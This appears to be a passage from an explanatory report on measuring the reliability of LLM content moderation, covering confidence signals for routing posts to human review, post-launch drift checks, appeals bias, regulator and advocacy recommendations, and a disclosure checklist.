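| Model | No human review | Least certain fifth reviewed | Least certain half reviewed |
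|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |

Reviewing half of the items would catch about 76 percent of Gemma's errors but only 62 percent of OLMo's. A random half would catch 50 percent.

Token probabilities gave the best ranking of items for human review for all six models. The model's stated confidence was usually second, and agreement between five sampled answers was worst for five of the six. Hu scores each ranking by the error rate on the items left to the model, averaged over every possible amount of review. For Gemma, this was 8.2 percent with token probabilities, 9.7 percent with stated confidence and 16.3 percent with sampled agreement, which was hardly better than the roughly 17.3 percent expected from choosing items at random. Five samples allow only a few levels of agreement, and many items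 probably tied at five out of five. Larger models may behave differently, but sampled agreement is a poor default for choosing what people review.

The raw probabilities are also too high. On average, the models' confidence was 94 percent, but their accuracy was 74 percent. Hu corrected this by dividing the gap between the two answers' scores by a number fitted to labelled items, which was 6.2 for Gemma. This lowers a raw probability of 99 percent to about 68 percent. The correction makes a cut-off such as "review everything below 90 percent" meaningful, but it doesn't change the order of the items, so it can't fix a model whose wrong answers have the highest probabilities.

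Combining signals can work better than relying on one. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let models answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive" for lack of evidence, or "inconclusive" because the policy doesn't cover the case. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict whether each verdict was right, using these answers, the token probabilities and the stated confidence. On one test of GPT-4o-mini with 150 wrong verdicts, the combined method sent 148 cases to people, compared with 331 for the best single signal. The published scores imply that the combined method caught about 105 of the errors, compared with 117 for the single signal.

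The paper assumes that a review costs 64 percent as much as an undetected error. At that price, 148 reviews cost as much as 95 errors and prevent 105, so they save slightly more than they cost. But 331 reviews cost as much as 212 errors and prevent only 117. The paper reports a much larger saving, from $127 without review to $38, because its cost formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, the combined method cost at least as much as the best single signal for three of the nine models.

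The two "inconclusive" answers can help a platform decide where to send a post. One that leaves out the writer's identity can go to an experienced reviewer, and one that exposes a missing clause in the rule can go to the people who write it. Bachar and colleagues also found that written reasoning made models more confident without making their confidence more accurate. A platform that needs reasoning for good verdicts may therefore have to use something other than the model's confidence to choose which posts to review.

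Disagreement between two different models is one possible signal that a verdict is wrong, since the models may not share every mistake. The tester can compare signals by using each one to pick a tenth of the 620 posts for review, then counting how many of the 39 wrong verdicts are in that tenth. A random tenth would include about four.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) goes further and sets the cut-off so that, with a chosen level of confidence, the error rate among the cases the model decides itself stays below a chosen limit. When the model is uncertain, the system first searches the web, then sends the case to a person if that doesn't help. Even when the overall error rate is below the limit, the rate for one kind of post can be much higher. If the model decides 1,000 posts itself and makes 20 errors, its overall error rate is 2 percent, but if all 20 errors are among 50 reclaimed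 posts, the rate for those posts is 40 percent. The platform should check the cut-off for each kind of post.

### Checks after launch

The platform should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends rechecking a model against human labels whenever the provider updates it. The platform should also repeat this test after changing the rule, the prompt, the sample posts or the temperature. Providers can change the software around a fixed version without notice, so it makes sense to rerun the test set on a schedule, perhaps monthly.

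Some verdicts will change between runs even under the same conditions. Suppose two such runs normally disagree on 4 percent of the 620 posts, or about 25. If 45 verdicts change after an update, and 36 of them go from "allow" to "remove", the model has almost certainly become stricter, because random changes would go in both directions about equally.

Repeated use makes a test set less informative. Staff adjust the prompt until it handles the familiar posts, and published posts may end up in a later model's training data. The platform should keep the test posts private and add fresh ones each time. If a new model scores 97 percent on the old posts and 90 percent on the fresh ones, the fresh posts may be harder. Running the previous model on both sets helps to check this. If that model scores about the same on each, the new model has probably memorised the old posts, or someone has tuned the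 prompt to them.

The test set also can't include slang that didn't exist when the panel wrote it. To check how the model handles newer slang, the platform needs people to label random samples of live posts without seeing the model's decisions. In the invented month, a random 400 of the removals would contain about 25 mistakes, 22 of them reclaimed posts. A random 400 of the allowed posts containing the word would include about five missed violations, which an audit of removals alone would not find.

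Appeals take less work to collect, but they are a biased sample of removals. Suppose users appeal 5 percent of the 3,500 wrong removals of reclaimed posts and 40 percent of the 400 wrong removals of quotations. The platform would get 175 appeals of the first kind and 160 of the second, and might conclude that the two problems are about equally common. If users also appeal 1 percent of the 59,500 correct removals, 36 percent of all appeals will succeed, although only 6 percent of the removals were wrong. Appeals are still a good source of new test posts, because they reveal mistakes that the panel didn't think of. People should decide appeals, since the model that made the mistake would often repeat it.

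### What the Oversight Board and EFF want

In its October 2026 call for comments, the Oversight Board asked for advice on testing, auditing, appeals, and routing posts to human reviewers. Its guidance will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It had not published that guidance by early December 2026.

The Oversight Board's earlier statements suggest what it may recommend. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, which it published in 2024, called for continual evaluation of how automated systems perform for the users most at risk. In March 2026, Aswad and colleagues called for regular audits based on actual performance. They also urged Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) across different cultures and conflict zones. Confidential access lets the Board examine the system, but outsiders can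 check the Board's conclusions only if Meta or the Board publishes the error rates.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, warns in its published response to the call that people use humour and disclaimers to make abuse look harmless. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* describes examples from the submission, including hateful posts labelled as comedy or education, and comments whose meaning depends on the news story above them. For the slur rule, testers could add "for educational purposes" to some of the disguised abuse and include replies with the posts they answer.

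The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries more about wrongful removals. In July 2026 it published eight recommendations for companies and lawmakers. It wants companies to audit their automated systems regularly for bias, particularly in languages with little training data, among marginalised groups and in conflict zones. Companies that buy moderation from outside vendors should audit the vendors too. EFF also wants users to be able to appeal and explain the context of a post, and human moderators to decide those appeals promptly.

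EFF also argues that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. For the slur rule, this could mean having people check every removal, which would take 634 hours in the invented month. The case for doing so is strong for reclaimed posts, on which the model failed, but weaker for plain abuse, where the model missed one post in 124 and tired moderators also make mistakes. EFF quotes the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for content moderation, which allow automated removal only with "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. The quoted principle gives no number, so a company that adopts it still has to set limits like those in the example and defend them publicly.

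EFF also cites leaked Meta documents showing that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This could mean that 77 percent of the deletions were wrong or, far worse, that the algorithms deleted 77 percent of nonviolent posts. A useful report has to state the denominator of each percentage.

### What a reliability report should disclose

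- **Rule:** the full text, its date, and any instructions or sample posts that the model receives with it.
- **System:** the model version, prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, whether caching was on, and how many runs decide a post.
- **Test posts:** how many of each kind, where they came from, their languages, and whether anyone has published them or used them to adjust the prompt.
- **Labels:** who the labellers were, whether they included members of the targeted group, how often they agreed, and how the adjudicator settled disputes.
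- **Indeterminate posts:** how many there were and what share the model removed.
- **Limits:** every limit, the date the platform set it, and any later change.
- **Errors:** false removals and missed violations for each kind of post and each language, with counts and confidence intervals.
- **Stability:** flip rates for each kind of post, the number of runs, and the dates of those runs.
- **Wording:** the highest and lowest error rates across the approved paraphrases.
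- **Paired cases:** the pair score for each kind of pair, and whether the model usually removed both posts or allowed both.
- **Comparison:** the error rates of working moderators and of a simple word list on the same posts.
- **Live posts:** how the platform sampled them, what share were violations, and what share of removals were right.
- **Human review:** which posts go to people, what share of all posts that is, and the error rate on the rest.
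- **Appeals:** how many users appealed, how many succeeded, and who decided.
- **Changes:** every update to the rule, prompt or model since the last report, with results from before and after.
- **Failures:** every limit the model missed, and what the platform did about it.
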